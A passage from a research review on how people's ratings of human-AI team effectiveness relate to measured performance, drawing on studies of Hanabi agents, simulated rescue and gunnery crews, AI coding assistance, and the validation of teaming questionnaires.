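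An observer using markers can assess the software as well as the person. For example, the observer can record whether a drone warned the operator before changing course without deciding whether the drone was trying to help, so markers can avoid the problem with "actively work to". However, they require trained observers, and somebody must still decide what good practice is for a machine. An observer may approve of a warning before every change of course, but an operator who receives forty warnings in five minutes may disagree.

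## Do people's ratings agree with how well the team performed?

Ratings can disagree with performance in two ways. Bias is a tendency to rate too high or too low overall. Discrimination is the degree to which better performance gets higher ratings. People can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose that two operators fly the same three missions with identical results, and that each estimates after every mission what percentage of the targets the team labelled correctly:

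| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Operator A's estimate | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Operator B's estimate | 70 | 40 | 70 | 60 |

Operator A overestimates the team's score by 20 points on every mission but ranks the missions correctly. Operator B's average estimate is right, but B's individual estimates don't correlate with the results. If each mission used a different version of a system, a researcher could learn which version was best from A's estimates but not from B's. A commander deciding whether a map is accurate enough for a convoy would get a wrong number from either operator.

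*Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that monitor their own errors, borrows this distinction from research on human confidence, where discrimination is usually called sensitivity. It warns that a measure that doesn't make this distinction can conflate different sources of error.

Researchers can calculate bias only if the rating and the score use the same unit. They can't tell whether a 4 out of 5 for effectiveness is too high or too low for a team that labelled 85% of its targets correctly, because nobody has defined what percentage a 4 stands for. Most ratings of human-autonomy teams have this problem, so researchers can use them to measure discrimination but not bias. To measure bias, they have to ask people to estimate something that can be checked, such as the number of targets found or the time a job took.

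### The same person's missions, or different people's

Ratings can track performance well across one person's missions but poorly across different people. Suppose a generous operator's team scores 50, 60 and 70 on three missions, and the operator rates them 5, 6 and 7 out of 7. A stricter operator's team scores 70, 80 and 90, and the operator rates them 2, 3 and 4. Each operator's ratings correlate perfectly with the team's scores, but the better team gets the lower ratings, so the correlation across all six missions is −0.38.

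The correlation within each person matters when comparing versions of a system, because it indicates whether operators notice when their team does better. Finding out which teams need more training depends on the correlation between people, which differences in personal standards can make useless. Researchers can separate the two correlations only when each person rates more than one mission or game. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, 94 people each played the card game Hanabi with a human and with two artificial agents.

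### A benchmark from people working without machines

People judge their own performance imperfectly even when no machine is involved. Mabe and West (1982), in *Validity of Self-Evaluation of Ability*, combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and measures of their performance. Zell and Krizan (2014) found the same average correlation in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, which pooled 22 earlier meta-analyses. They found closer agreement when people rated a specific ability instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar or simple.

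Ratings by other people match performance somewhat better. Bommer and colleagues (1995) compared ratings of employees with objective records such as sales, and found a correlation of 0.39 after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable.

These reviews mostly concern individuals, and a team member may find it harder to judge a whole team than one person's work. If the reviews are still used as a rough benchmark, a correlation of about 0.3 between ratings and scores in a human-autonomy team would be ordinary, and the machine would not necessarily be the cause of the disagreement.

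### Card games with artificial partners

In the Hanabi experiment with 241 people, Siu and colleagues had each person play four games with each of two agents. They discarded the first game with each agent as practice. After each set of games, players answered questions about the agent, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average game score, so they had a reason to care about how well they scored.

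The correlation between the teamwork rating and the game score was 0.35. But one of the eight agents chose its moves at random, and nearly everyone recognized it as a bad partner. Without that agent, the correlation fell to 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. A pair that scored ten points more, in a game with a maximum of 25, rated its teamwork only about two points higher.

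The random agent's effect on the result shows why correlations from different studies can be hard to compare. Ratings discriminate better when performance varies a lot, so a researcher who includes one very poor system will get a stronger correlation than one who compares several good systems. Comparing good systems is more common in practice, because a teammate that acts at random can be rejected without a questionnaire.

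Players could have judged their scores accurately and still given ratings that had a correlation of only 0.20 with those scores. The six questions covered trust, predictability and mutual understanding as well as teamwork, and an unpredictable partner can still help the team win. Each player also rated only two agents, so differences in personal standards probably lowered the correlation.

The 29 people in the 2021 Hanabi experiment answered more direct questions about performance. Agreement with "The team is playing well" and with "This game went well" each correlated with the score at about 0.28, close to the benchmark from people working alone. Players' ratings of their own performance and of the agent's did not correlate significantly with the score. At the end, players judged the rule-based agent the better player of the two, although scores with the two agents were similar.

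Three people reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent, one short of a perfect score, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for the rule-based agent. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with the rule-based one. These players could hardly have overlooked such a difference, so they evidently wanted something from a partner besides points.

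In 2021 it was unclear whether people would dislike any agent that had learned the game by itself. The larger experiment showed that they do not dislike all such agents, because several trained with a newer method received some of the highest ratings, above most of the rule-based agents. The earlier result applied only to one learned agent and its habits.

### Rescue teams that rated themselves highly and scored badly

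In *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied 113 three-person teams that searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic treated victims, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter could detect from a distance which rooms held victims. In 84 of the teams, an AI advisor followed the mission and gave advice on teamwork but could not rescue anyone. Fourteen teams had a human advisor, and 15 had none.

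After each mission, members rated their team's processes on the survey by Mathieu and colleagues that was also the source of the drone study's coordination question. The researchers had already sorted the teams by task potential and teamwork potential. They based task potential on gaming experience, sense of direction and a short skills test, and teamwork potential on sociability, a preference for working in groups and the ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes.

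Teams with low task potential and high teamwork potential had the worst mission scores of the four combinations but gave the highest ratings of team process. The combination of the two potentials had a statistically significant effect on both the scores (p = .015) and the ratings (p = .02), though it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in each.

Using the process ratings to measure effectiveness would have ranked the worst teams first. But the members may have been right about their teamwork, since the survey covered team processes rather than rescues, and people who communicate well can still be slow at finding their way around a virtual building. People who enjoy working in groups may also rate any group kindly, in which case the ratings partly reflected how much the members like group work.

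The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because it consists of averages for each type of team. Within one type, the teams that rescued more victims may well have rated themselves higher. Bendell and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could check this.

### Gunnery crews, confidence and trust

The US Army's Wingman project paired a crewed vehicle with an armed robotic one. In *Team Trust Metrics—Wingman Simulation Study*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) recruited 28 cadets to work in pairs in a simulator. One cadet drove the robotic vehicle and the other controlled its weapon, while a retired master gunner played their commander. Each pair completed two exercises of five target engagements each.

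The average scores in the two exercises, 61 and 65 out of 100, did not differ significantly, but targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first exercise and only 50 in the second. The cadets' confidence in their team's ability to operate the vehicle rose by half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .026), and the work felt less mentally demanding. Scoring about the same with half the time is arguably an improvement, so their growing confidence may have been justified.

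The scores were also unstable. The published totals for 12 crews correlate at about −0.26 between the two exercises, and the crew with the second-highest total in the first exercise had the lowest in the second. With so few crews, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. But no questionnaire can agree closely with both scores if one barely predicts the other.

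Schaefer and colleagues concluded that performance scores and self-report don't fully capture team trust, and they recommended adding measures of communication, behaviour and physiology. Their conclusion is about trust and doesn't establish that crews misjudged how well they had done. The cadets answered questions about confidence, readiness, stress and trust, and only one item, in a workload questionnaire, asked about their results.

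Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, report on soldiers who fired live ammunition at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Crews often reached qualifying scores while reporting low to moderate trust. The soldiers did many of the tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology, which may explain this result. If a crew qualifies by working around its autonomous systems, its low trust rating and its good score are both accurate.

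### What people using AI assistants believe about their results

Some of the best evidence on bias comes from studies of people using AI to help with their own work, because the researchers asked for estimates they could check. These studies examine assistance rather than full teaming, since the AI usually has no distinct role and the person decides when to use it.

In a 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had reduced it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

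METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", and later results support that judgment. In an update, METR (2026) estimated that with newer tools, developers from the original trial took 18% less time when they could use AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are uncertain, and they may understate the speedup because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment could be the ones that AI speeds up most. The 2025 developers still misjudged the tools they had used, even if their estimate would fit later tools better.

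An average error of this kind reveals bias but doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well people can tell better performance from worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, provides a little evidence on this. It estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. Developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. But these were forecasts, and people's judgements after the work could be better or worse.

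The measure of performance can also become outdated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. Each task may then take longer even though the developer gets more done in a day. If such a developer reports a large speedup but the task timer shows none, the timer may be the worse measure.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues found that people overestimated their performance in a different task. In their paper, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026), 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from a US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately.

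Other people underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted how many of the six items on a final test they would get right. All five groups scored higher on average than they had predicted, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI and no further intervention. The differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = .219).

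The same experiment measured discrimination separately, as the chance that a person felt more confident about a randomly chosen correct answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence was no guide to which answers were right, and 1 means that it was a perfect guide. The average was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 in the group with AI alone, and again the five groups did not differ significantly. People were too pessimistic overall, but their confidence was a fair guide to which answers were right. The calculation excludes the more than two-fifths of participants who got every item right or every item wrong.

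### Better proposals and lower expectations

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Experts scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. Compared with proposals from people working alone without AI, those from people working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and those from pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

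After submitting, participants said whether they expected their proposal to rank in the top 10%. Those with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect this than people working alone without AI, even though their proposals were better. The researchers describe this as a disconnect between actual and perceived performance.

People who used AI may still have been overconfident, but less so than the others. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with 5.8% from people working alone without AI. If, for example, 30% of the people without AI had expected to reach the top tenth, about 21% of those with AI would have expected to, which is still more than the share that succeeded in any group.

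The question was also about rank, which depends on how well competitors do. Participants did not know that others were working under different conditions. Someone with an AI assistant could reasonably assume that everyone had one, and conclude that a better proposal would not rank higher. A question about the quality of the proposal might have produced the opposite result.

The experiment also tested how well people could judge their own ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the idea that experts considered the best of the five about 50% of the time, while pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time, so pairs with AI could still tell good ideas from bad, but less well than pairs without it. Even so, the ideas they chose were better on average, because AI had raised the quality of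 all five.

### Why ratings and results diverge

People often can't observe performance directly, so they infer it partly from how hard the work felt. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how quick, fluent answers from AI remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. This could explain why people overestimate results they obtained with AI. It would also fit the NASA study's finding that dispatchers preferred their tools for efficiency even though the tools had slowed them down.

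But ease does not always make people confident. At Procter & Gamble, participants with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than those without it, but had lower expectations for their proposals. Many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final versions. They may have enjoyed the work while doubting text they had not written, although the experiment did not test this. AI would therefore have raised people's ratings of how they felt and lowered their ratings of how well they did.

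Missing feedback is another cause. The drone operators apparently never learned their scores, and they gave their lowest rating to the version in which nobody chose a wrong route. The software developers knew roughly how long each task had taken, but not how long it would have taken without AI, so they had to guess the speedup. Any question about how much a machine helped requires the same kind of guess.

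Feedback alone does not make ratings match scores, as the Hanabi players show. Their opinions seem to have depended heavily on moves that looked foolish. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent that discarded a playable card one percentage point more often would lose about nine of the 35 points on the teamwork rating. That estimate extrapolates beyond their data, because the agents, excluding the random one, differed by at most half a percentage point. Even so, a difference of half a percentage point would correspond to a drop of four or five rating points, more than the drop associated with losing 20 points in the game. An agent that makes rare but obvious blunders can therefore help its team score well and still be rated poorly.

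People may also be judging a different part of the work from the one the researcher scored. The rescue teams rated how they had worked together, while the score counted victims. In such cases, the rating and the score can both be right but have a low correlation because they measure different things.

### When trust and performance come from the same questionnaire

Researchers often report that teams with more trust perform better. If the same people rated both trust and performance, the result may be partly due to common method bias, in which the way two things are measured affects both measurements. For example, someone in a good mood may rate everything highly. Others tend to agree with any statement, try to keep their answers consistent, or know that the team won and assume that the teamwork must have been good.

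Suppose that trust and performance are completely unrelated, but that mood accounts for 30% of the variation in the ratings of each. If nothing else connects the ratings, their correlation will be

√(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30

A researcher could easily report this as a moderate effect of trust. The error is systematic, so adding participants would only make the false result look more certain. Attenuation is the opposite problem, in which random error hides a real relationship.

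In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 126 students and graduates planned and wrote science articles with either a human or an AI partner. Team performance had a correlation of 0.59 with trust and 0.73 with perceived communication, but what these correlations show depends heavily on who rated performance. Chen and Zhang write that three experts scored the articles from 0 to 10. However, the average performance score was 3.57 with a standard deviation of 0.44, almost the same as for trust (3.62 and 0.41), which participants rated on a questionnaire, so participants may have rated performance too.

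Those numbers would make sense if participants had also rated performance on a five-point scale. If they are expert scores, nearly every article was poor and the articles hardly differed. The correlation of 0.59 is strong evidence that trust goes with better work if the experts gave the scores, but if the participants did, it may show little more than that people who liked their partner also liked the result.

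Even a strong correlation between rated trust and rated performance leaves the link with actual performance almost entirely open. Call the correlation between the two ratings *a* and the correlation between rated and actual performance *b*. The correlation between trust and actual performance must then lie in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.59 and *b* is 0.20, the correlation between teamwork ratings and scores in Hanabi, then the correlation between trust and performance could be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.91. The teams with the most trust could perform much better than the others, much worse or no differently.

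Some such correlations are still informative despite common method bias. In the experiment by Eloy and colleagues, students' ratings of teamwork and performance responded to different changes in the agent, which could not have happened if a single overall impression had determined all their answers. Ficke's finding that trust and performance rose together in the drone missions is stronger evidence because the performance scores came from the simulator rather than the operators. The finding doesn't establish which caused the other, since operators rated their trust after flying and may have trusted the drones more because the mission had gone well.

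## Who says validated metrics are lacking, and why has the gap lasted?

A questionnaire with known reliability and validity would prevent some of these problems, or at least show how large they are. Researchers who study human-autonomy teams have written for years that they lack such tools. Some want new metrics, while others want the field to settle on a few existing ones.

### A sentence about missing metrics

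In the published chapter on their dispatcher study, Strybel and colleagues wrote that people who evaluate designs for human-autonomy teaming need methods and metrics for effectiveness and efficiency, "yet such metrics are currently lacking". They can't have meant that nothing existed, because their reference list includes a trust scale from 2000, a framework for measuring teamwork from 1997 and a 2009 chapter on how to judge performance metrics.

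In the conference slides for the same study, Strybel and colleagues suggested a shared testbed as one solution. A testbed is a task, usually simulated, on which researchers can try out different designs. Theirs would be generic but related to aviation, have scenarios that are easy to change, and be sensitive to changes in operator and system performance. They were asking for a better way to compare designs, of which questionnaires were only one part.

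Rebensky and colleagues quoted the sentence in 2022 and gave it as their reason for writing their own question about how effective the team was. A shortage of metrics is a good reason to write a new question, but it doesn't justify writing only one or using it without testing it first.

They also faced a narrower shortage than the quotation suggests. They had questionnaires, either established or adapted, for workload, stress and trust, but apparently none they considered suitable for measuring team effectiveness.

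### Seventy metrics and no benchmark

In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020) reported a different problem, the lack of an agreed set of benchmark metrics that would let developers compare one team's design with another's. This was despite the many metrics they found. Their table of metrics by function has about 70 entries, covering efficiency, timing, the mission and safety. A 2013 review had already examined 42 metrics for human-robot interaction, according to Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*.

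Some of the entries overlap, and some names refer to several different measures. For example, researchers use "neglect tolerance" to mean the time before an unattended robot's performance falls too low, the time needed to catch up, idle time, or the time a robot operates without intervention. Two laboratories could therefore report the same neglect tolerance but have measured different things.

The rating scales that Damacharla and colleagues single out as well documented cover workload, situation awareness and personal traits such as assertiveness, impulsiveness and perseverance. None covers how effective or coordinated a team was, although "team effectiveness" appears elsewhere in the review as a metric.

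A field can therefore have many metrics but too few validated ones, and having many can help cause the shortage. Suppose twelve laboratories each test 40 operators and find a correlation of 0.50 between rated and measured effectiveness. If each laboratory wrote its own question, the field has twelve measures, and the 95% confidence interval for each correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.70, so any one of the questions could be nearly useless or very good. If all twelve used the same question on comparable tasks, the field has one measure tested on 480 people, and the interval narrows to between 0.43 and 0.56.

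The National Academies committee found a growing number of competing methods for measuring trust, people's mental models of an AI system (their understanding of how it works) and the quality of an AI's explanations. It called for research to establish the reliability and validity of these methods. Ideally, it wrote, researchers would converge on a common set so that they could compare results across studies.

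The committee considered measures of workload and situation awareness to be well studied and validated for people working with automation. It did not include perceived team effectiveness in its list of things that need a common method. Its report is good evidence of a measurement problem in the field, but only indirect evidence about ratings of effectiveness.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "metric". The committee uses "measure" for a scale and "metric" for a threshold on that scale. An operator's response time in seconds is a measure, and a limit of 30 seconds is a metric. Most other authors use the two words interchangeably. In the committee's sense, a rating from 1 to 5 has no metric until someone decides which rating is good enough. Rebensky and colleagues set no such threshold for their effectiveness question.

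### Measures for other teams, for individuals and for single sessions

Even a well-tested questionnaire may come from the wrong setting. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises this concern about trust surveys, which researchers developed either for relationships between people or for automation. Such surveys may miss what is particular to a team that includes an autonomous agent. To address this concern, researchers would have to retest the existing surveys with autonomous teammates rather than write new ones. They would have to do the same with coordination questions from human teams.

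Others object that the usual measures describe the members or the result but not the teamwork. For this reason, *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* presents five teamwork measures for teams with several people and several robots. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper for a NATO meeting on human control of several drones, calls for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness that cover the people and machines together.

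Schelble, Barron and colleagues reviewed 76 experiments and found that researchers studied performance most, followed by workload, trust, situation awareness, coordination and shared mental models. They compared this list with Hackman's criteria and found that researchers had largely neglected two of them: whether the team can keep working together, and whether its members learn and have their needs met. Trust covers part of the first, since people who trust their teammates are more likely to keep working with them.

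Researchers had also measured coordination in so many direct and indirect ways that the reviewers doubted whether the results were comparable. They called this a jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. They asked for evidence that each measure captures its construct, which is closer to a call for validation than Strybel and colleagues' sentence is.

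The reviewers found almost no research that followed teams over time. Most teams had no history together and worked on a short task. In *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel of researchers argued that traditional ways of evaluating performance no longer capture how complex and changeable these teams are. The panel wanted methods that still work when a team's membership changes. This is harder than repeating a question after every mission, because if two agents join a team and one leaves, "our team" refers to a different group from one rating to the next.

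### What researchers have proposed since 2024

The US Navy wanted a shorter list of priorities than the 57 research objectives in the National Academies report. It brought together 23 specialists in human factors and computing and three serving sailors at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. The group named five priorities in results published in 2024. The two near-term priorities were metrics for the effectiveness of human-AI teams and testbeds for studying them. Dividing tasks between people and AI came next. The longer-term goals were multidisciplinary development teams and AI that is aware of its human teammates.

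The ranking reflected what the Navy needed and what seemed feasible, so the group evidently thought researchers could make progress on metrics soon. But participants recognised that they would first have to define what they were assessing and why. They did not endorse a particular questionnaire or say that effectiveness should be measured by ratings.

Huang, who had earlier led the US Army report on measures for crews with robotic vehicles, addressed the problem of definition more directly in *Toward a Generalized Model of Human-AI Team Effectiveness* (2025). This three-page extended abstract proposes a general model for evaluating how effective a human-AI team is. In the model, effectiveness changes over time and depends on many related variables. Huang intends other researchers to be able to add variables without changing the underlying framework.

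Such a model could help researchers decide what to measure and which measures should be related. For example, if good coordination improves performance in the model, a coordination scale unrelated to performance on a highly interdependent task is suspect. However, researchers would still have to write and test the questionnaire items, and a framework that can accommodate any new variable may be hard to prove wrong.

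Chen and colleagues call for standardised testbeds and benchmarks. They compared their survey of the field with 12 earlier ones and judged that only two, including the review by Damacharla and colleagues, fully covered metrics, and that none fully covered testbeds. They were explaining why their own survey was needed, so they may have judged the others a little harshly.

The complaints continued in 2026. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reviewed 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025, and performance was again the most common subject. The reviewers did not score the studies' quality because the methods and settings varied too much for one scoring system to be fair. They asked for more studies that follow teams over time and in their usual workplaces, as Schelble, Barron and colleagues had several years before. By then, researchers had begun to publish questionnaires designed for human-AI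 teams, so the claim that none existed was out of date, regardless of their quality.

### Which explanations have evidence?

Researchers have described several conditions that could explain why validated metrics are still lacking. There is good evidence that most of these conditions exist, but much less evidence that they caused the shortage.

Small samples make surveys hard to validate. Strybel and colleagues had six participants and Rebensky and colleagues analysed data from 41, too few to estimate precisely how well a question works. Mathieu and colleagues tested their survey on 714 human teams. Larger samples are also possible in research on human-autonomy teams, since the larger Hanabi experiment had 241 players and the trial at Procter & Gamble had 791 professionals. Cost and priorities probably matter more than any feature of these teams. A laboratory with money for 40 participants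 will usually spend it on testing an agent rather than a questionnaire.

Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues report in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that many developers use their own test plans and measures, which makes their findings difficult to compare. This is fairly direct evidence that custom testing helps explain why the gap has lasted. Damacharla and colleagues also found that researchers choose metrics to suit their own application. Participants in the Navy's project complained that they lacked easily adapted open-source testbeds and a central collection of realistic cases.

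Custom tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. Of the 76 experiments that Schelble, Barron and colleagues reviewed, 18 used one simulator of a drone crew and 15 used another simulator for missions with uncrewed vehicles. Together, these two testbeds account for more than two-fifths of the experiments. Sharing a task makes it easier to share a questionnaire, but researchers still have to agree on one.

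Researchers have had few chances to validate metrics with working agents in real jobs. All 76 experiments took place in simulations, and most of the agents could communicate only in limited ways or were "Wizard of Oz" agents, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. A questionnaire that works well with a hidden person may not work with real software, which makes different mistakes. Military testers were in a similar position in 2021, when Wojton and colleagues wrote that the human-machine teams the US Department of Defense was developing had never undergone formal test and evaluation.

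It is less clear that simulation delayed validation. Simulation helps researchers test a questionnaire because they can make an agent behave identically for every participant and can deliberately make its teamwork worse. They can still get results this way, though the results apply to a limited range of settings.

The gap has lasted partly because agents change quickly. A validation study can take years, and the agent may be obsolete before the study is published. The National Academies committee expected developers to update software continually and wanted user testing before each update, especially one that changes how people interact with the system. Hidalgo and colleagues also describe the development and evaluation of agents as constantly evolving.

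The idea that changes in technology prevent validation is mostly conjecture, and the NASA Task Load Index is a good counterexample. It dates from 1984, and researchers still use it with machines its developers could not have tested. A new agent doesn't necessarily change what a question means. For example, "How effective was your team?" probably keeps its meaning after an update that makes a drone label targets more accurately. The meaning might change if an update lets the drone discuss the plan, because the operator may begin to think of it as part of "your team". Researchers would need to repeat the validation after that kind of update, but could probably skip it after one that only improves accuracy.

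**The field has no shared definition or theory.** In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill, who co-wrote the review of 76 experiments, reports finding no common criteria for what counts as a human-autonomy team and much inconsistent terminology. Definitions of effectiveness vary too. Schelble separates individual members' results from the team's, while Hackman divides effectiveness differently. Hidalgo and colleagues add that many theories explain how human teams succeed, but none yet does so for human-agent teams.

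The lack of a shared definition is the most logical explanation for the gap, because nobody can show that a score measures effectiveness without first defining effectiveness. But a single research group can state its own definition and validate a scale against it. This lack therefore better explains why researchers have not agreed on a measure than why so few have validated one.

Researchers may also prolong the shortage when they cite it and then write their own question, because this adds another untested measure and the next group can make the same complaint. Rebensky and colleagues' paper fits this pattern, but one example doesn't show how common it is. Growing interest in measures that need no questionnaire may also have contributed. The National Academies committee noted a trend towards measuring teamwork unobtrusively, mainly from communication data, and thought that collecting signals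 from an AI system was a more promising way to measure the AI's teamwork than survey data. Researchers who share this view have little reason to spend years improving a survey.

### Should there be one metric for every mission?

Some researchers who want common metrics also give reasons to doubt that a single one would work. Damacharla and colleagues say the main difficulty is the wide range of applications, and they accept that factors such as the application and the number of agents limit how well every team can be placed on one scale. Wojton and colleagues' rule that measures should be relevant to the mission is another reason for doubt.

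The case against a general metric is strongest for results. A rescue team succeeds by getting people out alive, and a dispatcher succeeds by sending an aircraft to a suitable airport, so no natural unit covers both. Anyone can answer a general rating question, but each respondent has to decide what counts as success. If a medic and a dispatcher both rate their teams 4 out of 5, they have applied different standards to different goals, so the equal ratings don't mean equal success.

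If every study uses only its own measures, nobody can tell whether a finding about drones also holds for diverted flights. The usual proposal is that researchers share a core set of measures and add others for each task. Damacharla and colleagues take roughly this approach by looking for common metrics for the human, the machine and the team. Huang's model has a similar structure, with a fixed framework and variables that can change.

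The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has proposed a standard for testing and evaluating human-AI systems, which could support such an arrangement. A working group has started an outline, which is expected to cover methods, metrics, testbeds and scenario development. The outline also has a section on a system's intended operating conditions, so the standard could set common methods while allowing for differences between missions. The standard would be guidance for industry, and it is not clear from an outline whether the working group will agree on particular measures.

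The NASA Task Load Index shows that a general questionnaire can be useful for very different tasks. But respondents rate the demands they experienced, which they can judge without knowing whether the mission succeeded. Effectiveness depends on a goal outside the person, so a set of shared questions would probably work better for workload, trust and some aspects of teamwork than for results. For perceived effectiveness, the shared question could be whether the team reached its stated goal, and each study would specify the goal.

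Researchers could then use the shared question to compare relationships across missions, such as whether ratings follow performance more closely when operators receive feedback. They would still need several shared questions to test for measurement invariance.

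## Which questionnaires have been built for human-AI teams, and how well are they validated?

Since 2021, researchers have written several questionnaires specifically for people who work with AI agents. The main ones measure how cooperative an agent seems, whether people feel part of a team, how cohesive the team is, or how the team adjusts to an AI newcomer. Others measure trust. None measures how well the team achieved its goal. Some have good evidence that they measure what they are meant to, but all have gaps in their validation, which are easiest to see by comparing them with the usual validation steps.

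### From a list of questions to a validated scale

Researchers begin by defining the construct and writing more items than they expect to keep. They then often ask experts which items belong, and combine the answers into a content validity ratio:

ratio = (number of experts who consider the item essential − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

Berg, Neubauer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric Properties of Team Resilience and Team Complementarity*, used this formula for a questionnaire on team cohesion. They had 11 experts and dropped every item with a ratio below 0.59. An item stayed only if at least nine experts called it extremely important, since nine votes give a ratio of (9 − 5.5) ÷ 5.5 ≈ 0.64 and eight give 0.45. Respondents may still read an item differently from the experts who judged it relevant.

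The next step is to give the items to many people and see which answers rise and fall together. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers look for groups of related items without deciding on the groups beforehand. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the groups first and test whether the data fit. An item's loading measures how strongly it is related to the factor, the unseen attribute that the items in a group share. Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of the variation in answers to that item that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81% and 0.5 means 25%.

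Researchers can't test the fit of a single factor with only three items, which is a drawback of keeping scales short for participants' convenience. Three items give three variances and three covariances (which describe how each pair of items varies together). The model has to estimate six values from these, a loading and an error variance for each item, so it can always reproduce the variances and covariances exactly. Four items give ten variances and covariances for eight unknowns, so the model can fail to fit.

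Reliability comes next. Besides Cronbach's alpha, many researchers now report McDonald's omega, which doesn't assume that every item has the same loading.

The remaining steps concern validity. Convergent validity is evidence that scores correlate with another measure of the same or a closely related construct. Discriminant validity is evidence that scores correlate less with measures of different constructs. If operators' ratings of coordination correlated at 0.95 with how much they liked the drones, the coordination questionnaire would add almost nothing to a question about liking. Researchers also check sensitivity, which is whether scores change when the construct is known to have changed, for example after they make a drone send its alerts late. They assess criterion validity by comparing scores with an outside standard, such as the number of targets the team labelled correctly.

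Some questionnaires have passed some of these tests but haven't been given the others. Asiala and McCarthy's catalogue of measures, part of the series *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), includes several scales from research on human teams, on subjects such as social support and workload sharing. These scales predicted good outcomes for groups, but nobody had compared them with a similar measure of the same construct. In contrast, the developers of most newer questionnaires for human-AI teams compared them with other ratings but not with results.

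### Perceived cooperativity and the feeling of being a team

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (April 2026), by Christiane Attig and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck, presents two questionnaires. The first, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, covers how a partner behaves during a single joint task. It draws on joint activity theory, which describes what people need to carry out interdependent work and lists eight characteristics of a good agent, including making its intentions obvious, being predictable and responding to direction. From these characteristics, the researchers wrote 15 everyday statements beginning "I had the feeling that", such as "the agent was dependable", and kept 14.

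The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items in three subscales. The Team items are about the partnership ("The agent and I were a team"), the Self items about the respondent's own contribution ("I supported the agent"), and the Partner items about the agent's contribution ("The agent supported me"). People answer both questionnaires from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). For human partners, "the person" replaces "the agent" and the wording is otherwise almost the same.

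The researchers refined the items by discussing them among themselves, without an outside panel like the one Berg and colleagues used. However, they did ask participants in their first study how confident they felt about answering each item, which few developers do.

They collected data from 409 people in three studies:

- 94 students played Hanabi, two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one.
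- 182 online workers checked encyclopedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. One version did only what the user wanted, one also supplied sources, one also simplified the text against the user's wishes, and one failed to help.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's planner for long trips and charging stops. They answered only the cooperativity items, because the researchers judged that the planner had too little agency for the teaming items to make sense.

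Reliability was high, with an average alpha of 0.93 for cooperativity and 0.88 for all nine teaming items. The Hanabi study also provides the main published test of sensitivity:

| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
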